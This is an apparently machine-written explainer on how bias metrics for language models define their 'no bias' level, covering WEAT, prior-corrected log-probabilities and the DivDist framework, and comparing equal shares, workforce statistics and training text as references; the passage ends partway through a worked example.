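# The neutral level in association-based bias metrics for language models: how it is set and why it differs between models

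## What does a bias score compare, and where does its zero come from?

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to predict or write more text. Some of these patterns link social groups with traits and roles. In ordinary English, "she" appears near "nurse" more often than "he" does, and a model trained on that English learns the link. Bias metrics measure such links. A typical metric takes a *group term*, meaning a word or name for a social group ("she", "veterans"), and an *attribute*, meaning a trait, occupation or claim ("nurse", "good at math"). It then computes an *association score* for how strongly the model connects the two.

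An association score means little on its own, so researchers usually compare it with another group's score. They read one particular value of the result as "no bias". This value, the *neutral level*, is 0 for many metrics and 50% for others. Whoever designed the test decided what it stands for, even though it can look like a fact of arithmetic.

### Tokens and probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of rarer words or punctuation marks. Most current models read from left to right and give every token in their vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The nurse said that", a model might give "she" a probability of 0.60 and "he" 0.30. The numbers for "nurse" here and below are invented. An older kind, the masked language model, fills a blank from the words on both sides of it, as in "[blank] is a nurse". Much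 of the early work on bias metrics used the best-known masked model, BERT, which Google released in 2018.

For a left-to-right model, the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These products become tiny as sentences get longer, so researchers take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.05 and a *log-probability* of −0.69 − 2.30, or about −3.00. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the text is more likely.

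The difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. For the nurse sentence, ln 0.60 − ln 0.30 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because "she" is twice as likely as "he". If the two words were equally likely, the difference would be 0. This follows from the arithmetic alone and doesn't establish whether an unbiased model should score 0.

### Word vectors and the Word Embedding Association Test

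The first widely used bias metrics did without probabilities. They worked on word vectors, also called word embeddings: lists of numbers, typically about 300 per word, that an algorithm chooses so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity, or "cos" in the formulas below. To compute it, one multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each vector in turn. (A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.) The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In GESIS's *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)*, a tutorial for social scientists, vectors trained on ten toy documents give "berlin" and "paris" a similarity of 0.89, and "berlin" and "cat" 0.43.

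Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) built the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, on this measure in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which *Science* published in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times how quickly people sort words when, say, flowers share a response key with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. WEAT replaces reaction times with cosines. It needs four word lists: two lists of group terms, X and Y, and two lists of attributes, A and B. Each group term *w* first gets a score for how much closer it is to A than to B:

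$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a}) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

The effect size then compares the two groups, in units of the spread of all the scores:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

A small test might use "she" and "woman" as X, "he" and "man" as Y, and one attribute each for A ("nurse") and B ("engineer").

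| Group term | Cosine with "nurse" | Cosine with "engineer" | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| woman | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| he | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| man | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The female terms average 0.20 and the male terms 0.00. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.112, so the effect size is 0.20 / 0.112 = 1.79. The largest possible value is 2 when the lists are of equal length. Real results can come close to that. Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 in vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, using eight male and eight female first names, with career and family words as attributes.

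### What the zero of WEAT assumes

An effect size of 0 means only that both groups have the same relative closeness to the two attributes. Suppose "he" and "man" had scored 0.25 and 0.15, the same as "she" and "woman". The effect size would be 0, although all four words would be closer to "nurse" than to "engineer". The zero also depends on which attributes are contrasted. Replacing "engineer" with "surgeon" would change the effect size, and possibly its sign, even with the same vectors. The formula doesn't determine which contrast to use.

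The test's inventors used zero primarily as a statistical null hypothesis that the two lists do not differ. They also applied the test to flowers and insects, where a nonzero score (flowers are closer to pleasant words) harms nobody. They then adapted the formula to score fifty occupation words, including "nurse", by their closeness to female and male words. These scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation, taken from 2015 US labour statistics. Vectors that placed every occupation at zero would have lost that information, and whether that would be an improvement depends on what the vectors are for.

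So reading zero as "unbiased" adds a judgement to the formula. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in their survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, where they define "neutral" words as those that should have no connection to any social group "under some subjective worldview". *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026), which examines a BERT-type model for clinical text, instead compares every other group with white men. Its score is the log-probability of a word in a sentence about a patient from a given group, minus the log-probability of the same word when the patient is a white man. A score of zero means the word is equally probable for both.

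WEAT compares both groups and attributes, but many later metrics kept only the comparison between groups. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Missing Minimal Pair* that this can produce contradictory results. Using Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, they computed the average log-probability per token of "are good at math" after "Boys" and after "Girls". The values were −3.15 and −2.82, a difference of −0.33, which on the usual reading links girls with being good at math. For "are bad at math", the values were −3.26 and −2.78, a difference of −0.48, which also links girls with being bad at math. Across nine model configurations and four languages, 17 to 30% of the stereotypes they tested gave contradictory results of this kind. A likely explanation is that the model assigns these continuations a higher probability after "Girls" regardless of what they assert.

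Subtracting the second difference from the first cancels this general lean. The result is −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15. The sign has flipped, so "good at math" is now associated with boys relative to "bad at math". Both calculations use the same model and the same sentence about being good at math, but they define zero differently. In the first, zero means that the phrase is equally likely after both groups. In the second, it means that swapping the groups changes both phrases by the same amount.

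### Three things that papers call a baseline

Much confusion about neutral levels arises because papers use "baseline" for at least three different things. We can distinguish them with the example of a masked model that fills the blank in "[blank] is a nurse" with "she" at a probability of 0.60 and "he" at 0.30.

The *normative reference* is the pattern of associations that someone holds to be unbiased. The model makes "she" twice as likely as "he", so it leans towards women if the reference is equal shares. It leans towards men if the reference is a workforce in which nine nurses in ten are women, because "she" gets only two thirds of the probability that the two pronouns share. In *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o match descriptions of ADHD symptoms with "women", "men" or the irrelevant option "basketball".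 Their reference was the gender shares in a clinical sample of 2,257 adults, which they call a "proxy baseline", instead of a 50/50 split. The right reference depends on values and purpose, and cannot be determined by measuring the model.

A *control* is a second measurement that researchers subtract to remove effects unrelated to the link under study. The model may give "he" a higher probability in any sentence because "he" is more frequent in its training text. To measure this effect, researchers hide the occupation as well, leaving "[blank] is a [blank]". Suppose "he" now gets 0.50 and "she" 0.25. These values are the *prior*, the probability of a group term when the attribute is hidden. Relative to the prior, the word "nurse" multiplies the probability of "she" by 2.4 and that of "he" by 0.6. The corrected score is ln 2.4 − ln 0.6 = 1.39, twice the uncorrected 0.69. *Robust Bias Detection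 in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) justifies this correction by noting that the probabilities of group terms can differ even when the sentence contains no trait. The control isolates the effect of "nurse" but does not show whether that effect is fair. A researcher who compares the corrected score with 0 is still using equality as the reference, but 0 now means that "nurse" multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

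The *noise level* is how far a score varies by accident. Changing "[blank] is a nurse" to "[blank] works as a nurse" may move the score from 1.39 to 1.1 or 1.6, though the association has hardly changed. With that much variation, a score of 0.1 would be hard to tell from 0. WEAT includes a permutation test to check whether a result could be accidental. The test splits the group terms into two lists in every possible way, recomputes the score for each split, and counts how often it is at least as high as the score for the real grouping. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) points out that the effect size needs this test because a large value may be an artefact of how the vectors happen to lie in space. The miniature test above would fail because its four group terms allow only six splits, so even the most extreme result has a one-in-six chance of arising by accident. Two lists of eight names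 allow 12,870 splits.

Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) separate the control, the normative reference and the noise level in *WarBias*, a Ukrainian and English benchmark on stereotypes about veterans and internally displaced people. A language model generated the Ukrainian sentences, and human annotators reviewed them. The benchmark has 1,007 sentence pairs for 120 stereotypes, and each pair has one sentence that expresses the stereotype and one that counters it. The control is the same sentence with "people" in place of the group, and its log-probability is subtracted from that of the original. The main measure is the *preference rate*, the share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence gets the higher corrected score, and its normative reference is 50%. To estimate the noise level, they recompute the rate on 1,000 random resamples of the items and report the interval that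 covers 95% of the outcomes. In Ukrainian, the rate for Google's Gemma-3-12B was 73.9% for displaced people, with an interval that excludes 50%. For MamayLM-27B, a Ukrainian adaptation of a larger Gemma model, the intervals for both groups included 50%. The paper uses "baseline" in a fourth sense, for the first round of results, before any attempt to reduce the bias.

### Three families of metrics and their usual zeros

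Gallegos and colleagues sort bias metrics by what they take from the model: vectors, probabilities or generated text.

| Family | Typical comparison | Usual neutral level |
|---|---|---|
| Word or sentence vectors | Closeness of two groups to the same attributes | Effect size of 0 |
| Probabilities | Log-probability of a word or sentence for two groups | Difference of 0 |
| Probabilities, counted over many pairs | Share of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence scores higher | 50% |
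| Generated answers | Stereotyped choices against opposite choices | 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 50% |

Vector metrics were used mostly before large chat models. Probability metrics are still widely used for models whose internals are open to researchers, but their usual zeros vary more than the table suggests. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026), a benchmark of bias towards LGBTQ+ identities in Dutch models, treats 50% as parity but sets no threshold for "neutral" or "fair", because strong preferences in opposite directions can average out to 50%. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) prevents this cancellation by scoring each pair as the log-likelihood of the stereotyped text minus that of its opposite, then changing every negative score to 0 before averaging. The average can therefore be 0 only if no pair leans towards the stereotype. A model whose pairs scatter evenly around zero gets a positive bias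 score, although its preference rate would be 50%.

The third family is often the only option for closed models. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers cannot access the internal representations of most large models, so they have to judge the answers. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea behind WEAT to this setting. Its prompt gives a chat model a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and instructs it to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. If "Julia" goes with wedding words in 3 of 7 cases and "Ben" with office words in 6 of 7, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. Complete agreement with the stereotype gives 1. Bai, Wang and colleagues test their results against what they call the "unbiased zero baseline", which is a normative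 reference in the terms used above.

Apsel and Jones (2026) ran this test on newer models in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. Across fifteen stereotypes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 when it answered directly and 0.18 when it reasoned first. Llama 3.3 averaged 0.46 either way. Their score is the share of stereotyped choices among the career words plus the share among the family words, minus 1. A model that wrote "Ben" after every word would therefore score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. As in WEAT, an overall preference for one group cancels out, so a score of zero means only that the model showed no link between group and attribute.

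In question-answering tests, the model can decline to guess. Some questions in *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) leave out the information needed to tell which of two people did something, so the only correct answer is "Unknown". The bias score runs from −1 to 1 and shrinks in proportion to the share of "Unknown" answers, so a model that always declines to guess scores 0. A model that guesses every time, half with the stereotype and half against it, also scores 0, so the benchmark counts correct answers too.

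The same model can therefore score close to "no bias" on one test of generated answers and far from it on another. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 was almost perfect on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, the benchmark *ImplicitBBQ* builds on, choosing "not enough info" 98% of the time. On the word list, in a response they quote, it put "white" after all eight positive words and "black" after all eight negative ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

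## Should no bias mean equal shares, the real world or the training text?

*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) defines social bias as how far the observed associations between an attribute and a set of social groups diverge from a set of reference associations. Most papers on bias metrics take their normative reference for granted, but under this definition bias can be judged only once the reference is named. For example, a translation model that exactly reproduces the patterns of its training data has no bias relative to that data, but may have considerable bias relative to the society that uses it.

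### From associations to a distance

Bommasani and Liang's framework, DivDist (for "divergence between distributions"), turns the definition into three steps. For an attribute *T* and groups *G*₁ to *G*ₖ:

$$\mathbf{s} = [\mathrm{SoA}(T,G_1),\dots,\mathrm{SoA}(T,G_k)]$$

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{normalize}(\mathbf{s})$$

$$\text{bias score} = D(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{p}_0)$$

The first step measures the strength of association (SoA) between an attribute and each group, which is zero or more. For text, SoA is a count. The female SoA for nurses, for example, is the number of three-sentence passages that mention nurses and contain a female word but no male one, and the male SoA is the number that contain a male word but no female one. For word vectors, SoA is the cosine similarity between the average vector for the attribute and the average vector for the group. The second step turns the strengths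 into shares that add up to 1, by default by dividing each strength by their total. The third step measures how far these shares are from the reference shares **p**₀, by default by adding up the absolute differences across groups.

Suppose a model's association with "nurse" is 0.80 for women and 0.20 for men. The distance from equal shares is |0.80 − 0.50| + |0.20 − 0.50| = 0.60. Invented figures for two other reference points, real-world shares and training-text shares, give quite different distances.

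| Reference | Women | Men | Distance | Model leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | women |
| Workforce | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.14 | men |
| Training text | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | women |

The distance has no sign, so the last column is based on which group's share exceeds its reference. The model is the same in every row, but the direction of its bias flips depending on the reference.

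Official figures can be even more lopsided. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) takes its references from 2024 US Bureau of Labor Statistics data and lists dental assistants as 92% women. Measured against that figure, a model with the same 0.80 and 0.20 for the job would lean towards men by 0.24.

### Older scores have equal shares built in

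Many earlier metrics simply subtract one group's association from the other's. Bommasani and Liang prove that this amounts to choosing equal shares as the reference. Let *x* and *y* be the strengths for the two groups, with *x* at least as large as *y*. The older score is *x* − *y*. In DivDist, the first group's share exceeds one half by

$$\frac{x}{x+y}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{x-y}{2(x+y)}$$

and the second group's share falls short of one half by the same amount. Adding the two absolute differences gives

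$$D\left(\mathbf{p},\left[\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right]\right)=\frac{x-y}{x+y}$$

which is the older score divided by *x* + *y*. Both are zero only when *x* = *y*. The same goes for a difference of log-probabilities. (WEAT goes one step further and subtracts two such differences, so its zero demands less.)

The proof holds "up to scaling", and the scale differs between attributes. If "nurse" appears in 800 female and 200 male passages, the plain difference is 600 and the DivDist score is 0.60. If "midwife" appears in 90 female and 10 male passages, the difference is only 80 but the score is 0.80. The two methods have the same zero point and give each bias the same direction, but they can rank words differently by how biased they are.

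### What the tests of DivDist leave out

Bommasani and Liang put their measures through eight tests from measurement modelling, a social-science theory of how to validate measures of abstract qualities. The first is a sanity check on Wikipedia passages that people labelled on a scale from −0.5 (all male) to 0.5 (all female). "Carpenter" scored −0.5 and "nurse" 0.373. "Librarian" came out slightly male, which they attribute to Wikipedia's coverage of high-ranking librarians, most of whom are men. Automatic word counts ranked eight professions much as the human labels did, with a correlation of 0.90, and five annotators largely agreed with one another. Two of the other tests concern whether the formula matches the definition and how people use the measure. The main evidence of use so far is that HELM, a large benchmark suite for language models, adopted these measures as its default.

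Bias scores can also be tested by how well they predict the gender make-up of occupations. Scores from word vectors trained on text from each decade of the twentieth century followed the gender make-up of US occupations with a correlation of 0.83. For 104 present-day professions the correlation was 0.42, lower than the 0.51 for WEAT's association score. A bias score does better on this test the more closely it follows the labour market. If the researchers had used the labour market as their reference for no bias, vectors that followed it closely would have counted as nearly unbiased.

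Another test used the measures to check "debiasing" methods for word vectors. In all eight comparisons, the method lowered the score its designers had targeted. By the DivDist measure, however, bias fell in only one comparison and stayed level or rose in the other seven.

The last test, for sensitivity, changed one component of the metric at a time and compared the new scores with the old. Cutting the lists of group terms to three words left rank correlations of 0.85 or more. Replacing the sum with softmax, another way of turning numbers into shares, gave correlations between 0.79 and 1.00. Replacing the distance with the straight-line (Euclidean) one gave 1.00 throughout, which is expected with two groups because the two distances then differ only by a constant factor. Bommasani and Liang did not vary the reference in this test, although changing it reverses the result in the nurse example.

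### Equal shares

Equality is the easiest reference to use because it needs no data and works for any attribute in any country. Its zero also stays in the same place, since equal strengths become equal shares under any normalisation that treats the groups alike. If the cosine is 0.50 between "nurse" and "she" and 0.35 between "nurse" and "he", dividing by the sum gives "she" a share of 0.59, and softmax gives 0.54. Both shares lean towards women when the reference is equality. When the reference is a workforce in which women's share is 0.87, both lean towards men, because the gap between the women's and men's shares is smaller than the workforce's by 0.56 or 0.67, depending on the normalisation. This result means little, since a cosine is not a share and there is no reason why it should match a percentage of workers.

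The main difficulty with equal shares is that groups differ in size. Suppose group A makes up 90% of a population and group B 10%, and 1% of each group are nurses. Neither group is over-represented among nurses, but 90% of nurses belong to A, so a model that reflects this is 0.80 away from equal shares. Defenders of equal shares could reasonably use each group's share of the population as the reference instead, but that requires the outside data that equal shares were supposed to make unnecessary. The problem is severe for groups such as veterans or religious minorities and hardly arises for women and men, who are about equal in number.

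Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) draw the same contrast geometrically in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. One can compare a model's associations with an empirical space, built from how often words occur together, or with an "equidistant" space, in which every group term is equally far from the attribute. In their illustration, a model links "man" strongly with soccer, the empirical link is weaker, and in an ideal world there is no link. Their empirical space can represent either the underlying data or real-world statistics, which Bommasani and Liang treat separately.

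Cabello and colleagues also give a reason not to expect too much from reaching the ideal. In thirteen masked models of the BERT generation, they compared association scores with whether each model predicts women's word choices as well as men's. The two sets of results did not match. RoBERTa-base had one of the larger gender scores on a metric corrected for the prior (−2.32), but the smallest gap between women and men on one of the two accuracy measures. These models are old, but the argument behind the result does not depend on their age, because the people a word describes are often not the people who write it. Making "northern" neutral may mostly change how well a model serves southerners who complain about the north, rather than northerners themselves.

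### Real-world statistics

The case for using real-world shares as the reference is accuracy. Shrestha and Srinivasan argue that a model that does not match reality will mislead people, and that equality would be the wrong goal in medicine, where risks differ by age and sex. They say the target should depend on the application, with equality for social aims and real-world shares for factual ones, and they score the same models against both.

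For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average divergence was 0.0008 from equal shares and 0.118 from the US workforce. The paper concludes that the model has no bias by the first standard and notable bias by the second. Both results arise because the model's scores for women and men are almost the same for every job. Under the paper's formula, an exact 50/50 split gets 0.184 for an occupation with 10% women, close to the model's average of 0.181 for male-dominated jobs. The method may contribute to the even split, because it compares the loss (how badly the model predicts a text) of whole sentences that differ in a single gendered word. If that loss is an average per token, as is usual, one word can change it only a little.

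Models look much less balanced in the text they generate. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models matched neither equal shares nor real-world statistics. The gender shares they produced for occupations were closer to the real shares than to an even split, and in a comparison of 14 US occupations, the models tended to exaggerate the real imbalance.

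The opposite error also occurs. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for short stories about people in 15 occupations without stating their gender. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the share of characters who were women was higher than women's 2025 share of US workers in that occupation. Each stage of training after the first widened the gap, and the final model's odds of writing a female character were about three times the base model's. Whether this is a bias towards women depends on the reference. If 20% of workers in a job are women and 40% of the characters are, the stories lean towards women by 0.40 against the workforce and towards men by 0.20 against equal shares.

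The usual objection is that workforce figures are the product of unequal treatment. A model that gets a perfect score will still reproduce the imbalance, and may help to preserve it if people use the model to write job advertisements or screen applicants. Gadhia and colleagues avoid this by treating the official figures as a point of comparison rather than a target. That seems right for research, but a developer deciding what the model should do still needs a target.

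A real-world reference also depends on which population it describes. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) examines translation from Basque, which does not mark gender, into Spanish and French, which do. It uses labour statistics from the Basque Country as its reference. One of its scores is 0 when a system produces feminine forms as often as the reference implies, and 1 when it produces them twice as often. The same translations could score differently against Spanish or French labour statistics. Within a single country, official categories also fit job titles poorly. Gadhia and colleagues had to use "managers, all other" for entrepreneurs, and a category that includes library staff for teachers. Many attributes, such as "good at math" or "trustworthy", have no official statistics.

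### The training text

Comparing a model with its training text separates the bias the model added from the bias already in the text. Of the three reference points, only the training text can be used to test the common claim that language models amplify bias.

Bommasani and Liang ran such a comparison on GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI released in 2019. They measured gender associations in its training text, in the vectors of its final layer and in 250,000 samples of its output. The vectors were more biased than the text, but the output was marginally less biased than the text. For one attribute, the score rose by 0.176 from text to vectors, then fell by 0.166 from vectors to output. In all eight cases they list, the two changes were in opposite directions.

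That pattern may come from the difference in measurement methods. The study measured bias in the training text and the output by counting words, but had to use a trained classifier for the vectors. If the classifier gives higher readings than the word count, bias will seem to rise inside the model and fall again in the output. The comparison between training text and output is more reliable because it uses the same method for both, and it did not support the idea that training reliably amplifies bias.

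*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) found a different result for a later model, OLMo 7B, a predecessor of OLMo 3. It compared the model with Dolma, the public collection of text it was trained on. In a large sample of Dolma, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones, and women were scarcer than in the US workforce. The base model mentioned women even less often than Dolma does, while two versions trained further for conversation mentioned them more often. The comparison is a little uneven, because the base model completed sentences while the other two answered questions.

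Thaler and colleagues also measured distance from equal shares, on a scale where 0.5 is the maximum for two groups. The average was 0.25 for Dolma, 0.35 for the base model and 0.25 for the final chat version. Dolma and the chat version therefore score as equally biased, although Dolma has too few women for equality in most occupations and the chat version has too many. For healthcare support jobs, the distance rose from 0.01 in Dolma to 0.37 in the chat version.

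The training text is a weak standard of fairness. A model that copied Dolma perfectly would score zero however few women appear in Dolma, and the developers who chose the text would not be held responsible for its imbalance. The standard is also often impossible to use. In the conference version of their paper, Bommasani and Liang (2024) say they chose GPT-2 because they knew of no other model whose training data, weights and large-scale output samples were all public. Chat models raise a further problem because they learn from several bodies of text in turn. In the first set of conversational examples for OLMo 3, female words are 7.7% more frequent than male ones, but most mentions of the 15 occupations are male. Gadhia and colleagues found that neither count explains why the odds of a female character more than doubled at that stage.

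### When treating groups alike is wrong

A more basic objection to equal shares is that some differences between groups are real and matter. US law has applied the military draft only to men. If a model gives men 0.95 of its association with "drafted" and women 0.05, the gap between their shares is 0.90, but the association is mostly accurate. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks reward models for ignoring such differences. Of the benchmarks that measure associations, 19 took equal treatment as their standard and 4 did not.

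Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks to test whether models recognize when groups should be treated differently. Each has 1,000 questions where the correct answer distinguishes between two groups and 1,000 where it treats them the same. Some benchmarks use factual questions, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. Others use questions that depend on a stated value, such as which of two assumptions about a person would do more harm. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructions to be unbiased usually lowered scores on the new benchmarks. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would then deny that either sex was.

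One reply is that the models may see the differences but still fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, using the four value-based benchmarks on ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They had each model decide whether group membership should matter before answering. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, this method produced the highest share of correct answers on the questions that call for a distinction.

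The models probably did little to identify when group membership matters. It should matter in half the questions, but GPT-5.6 Luna classified it as relevant in 96.7% of those on affirmative action and 10.6% of those on cultural appropriation. On two of the four benchmarks, replacing this initial classification with a deliberately wrong one barely changed the final answers. Any prompt that makes a model distinguish between groups more often will raise its score on questions that call for a distinction, but Wang and colleagues had already found that such prompts also lead models to distinguish where they shouldn't.

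Defenders of equality can point to that last result. Wang and colleagues accept that treating groups differently in the wrong place is discrimination, and a blanket rule of equal treatment at least prevents it. Their value-based answers are also open to dispute. One of their benchmarks is based on the assumption that under-representation in a desirable job calls for affirmative action, which many people reject. Wang and colleagues advise users to pick only the benchmarks whose values they share.

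The objection has a narrower consequence for association scores. Wang and colleagues consider sentence completions such as "The woman worked as" too underspecified to test difference awareness, because they don't specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it should be. The researcher has to make that choice, and in DivDist can do so by setting **p**₀ separately for each attribute. It can be all men for the US draft, where the law settles who can be drafted, and equal shares for "good at math". The draft example's score then falls from 0.90 to 0.10, and the math example's score does not change.

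## How is a neutral level computed from a model's probabilities?

Whatever the normative reference, a model's probabilities also depend on word frequency, sentence length and idiomatic phrasing, which are not bias in the usual sense. Subtracting a control for these influences has the same effect as moving the neutral level of the raw score away from zero, by an amount that depends on the control.

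### Dividing by the prior

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, introduced the correction for the prior, using BERT and templates such as "[group] is a [attribute]". If *p*<sub>tgt</sub> is the probability of the group term with the attribute visible and *p*<sub>prior</sub> is the prior, the association between the two is

$$\text{association} = \log\frac{p_{\text{tgt}}}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

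and the bias score is the association for one group minus the association for the other. With invented numbers for "programmer":

| | "he" | "she" | Log ratio of "he" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "programmer" visible | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| "programmer" hidden | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Association | 0.22 | 0.69 | −0.47 (difference) |

"He" is five times as likely as "she" when the sentence includes the word "programmer", so the raw ratio favours men. But when the occupation is hidden, "he" is eight times as likely as "she". The word "programmer" therefore narrows the gap, and the corrected score favours women by 0.47. On the raw log scale, the neutral level is 2.08, the natural log of 8, instead of 0.

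The division removes anything that makes one pronoun more likely than the other in this sentence frame, including any bias the frame already carries. Suppose a model defaults to men for every job, giving "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.05 whatever the occupation. Every corrected score is then 0. That score correctly measures what the word "programmer" adds, but it hides the eight-to-one ratio, which is a problem for anyone whose software lets the model fill in pronouns.

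Kurita and colleagues tested the method on five WEAT word lists. Cosines between BERT's vectors gave no significant results at the 1% level, while the new score gave significant results on all five lists, with effect sizes from 0.85 to 1.13. This is good evidence for using probabilities instead of vectors, but it barely tests the correction for the prior. As *The BIAS Detection Framework* explains, the effect size compares two lists of attributes, and the prior shifts every attribute's score by the same amount. In the example, the shift is −2.08 for "programmer" and would be the same for any other occupation in the same template. Subtracting one list's average from the other's cancels the shift, and the shift doesn't change the standard deviation. As long as all attributes go into the same templates, the uncorrected log ratios would have given the same effect sizes.

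The prior matters when each attribute is classified separately. Kurita and colleagues took 1,000 well-paid job titles from a Maryland county's payroll and found that 88.5% were more strongly associated with "he" than with "she", relative to the prior. So were 80.0% of positive character traits and 78.9% of negative ones. Because the rates for positive and negative traits are so close, the skew toward "he" probably comes more from a poorly matched prior than from the model associating men with good or bad character. The prior is computed from a sentence of the form "[blank] is [blank]", which can end in "here" or "over" as easily as in "generous", so it may not suit sentences about character.

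Another way to keep the group term's frequency out of the score is to leave the term visible and score the other words. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) does this for 1,508 pairs of sentences such as "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". It keeps the words that differ, such as "John" and "his", visible, hides each shared word in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives the hidden words. "John" may be much more common than "Shaniqua", but the model never has to predict either name.

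With exact probabilities, the two approaches agree. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "programmer" given "he", divided by its probability given "she", is

$$\frac{0.50/0.40}{0.10/0.05} = 0.625$$

and the logarithm of 0.625 is −0.47, as before. In practice they can differ, because a masked model's predictions for different blanks need not be consistent with one another, and because hiding one word at a time only approximates the probability of all the shared words together.

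The prior correction is still in use for masked models, and *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), a study of gender cues in BERT, describes it as part of the standard toolkit of sentence templates. Templates are harder to write in languages with grammatical gender. In Italian, "Lui è un programmatore" and "Lei è una programmatrice" differ in the article and noun as well as the pronoun, so a model can infer the pronoun from the other words. Puttick and Kurpicz-Briki (2025), in *Detecting Bias and Intersectional Bias in Italian Word Embeddings and Language Models*, avoided this by reducing the template to just the group term and attribute. Only one of their ten tests on an Italian BERT showed significant bias, and they suspect that the crude template weakened the method.

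### Replacing the group with "people"

Dividing by the prior corrects for how common a group term is. Claims about a group can also be common or rare, which matters for tests that compare two claims about the same group. StereoSet, a 2020 benchmark, checks whether a model prefers "strong" or "weak" in a sentence about men. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, reran such tests with a different group in each sentence. In the gender set, the masked model RoBERTa chose the stereotyped word in 71% of the original sentences and in 64% of the same sentences with the gender swapped. Across five datasets, scores for the two versions correlated at 0.88 to 0.97. Most of the apparent preference for stereotypes was therefore a preference for certain words regardless of the group. Part of the reason is that the stereotyped words tended to be more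 common in Google's book corpus.

The swapped sentences work as a control, but they need a second group, which may attract stereotypes of its own. A general noun such as "people" avoids choosing a second group, though it may not be neutral itself. Such a noun also helps with left-to-right models, which have no blank in which to hide a word. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022), which studies how models link the parts of compounds such as "shower curtain", adapted the formula of Kurita and colleagues by putting a neutral word where a masked model would have the blank.

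Makovska and colleagues use "people" in this way for their sentences about veterans and displaced people. For a sentence *x* and its control *x*ₙ, the score is

$$\delta(x) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

Let *S* be the stereotyped sentence and *C* the one that counters it. The stereotype counts as preferred when δ(*S*) > δ(*C*). Writing out both scores and moving the terms around gives

$$\log p(S) - \log p(C) \;>\; \log p(S_n) - \log p(C_n)$$

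The left-hand side is the model's raw preference for the stereotype when the sentences are about veterans, and the right-hand side is its preference when they are about people in general. This second preference is the model's neutral level for this pair of sentences, and it differs between pairs and between models.

To see what drops out, we can split each sentence into the noun and the rest. Take "Veterans lose their temper at work" as *S* and "Veterans stay calm when colleagues argue" as *C*, with invented log-probabilities:

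| Sentence | Noun | Rest of the sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, "Veterans" | −9 | −21 | −30 |
| *S*, "People" | −6 | −21 | −27 |
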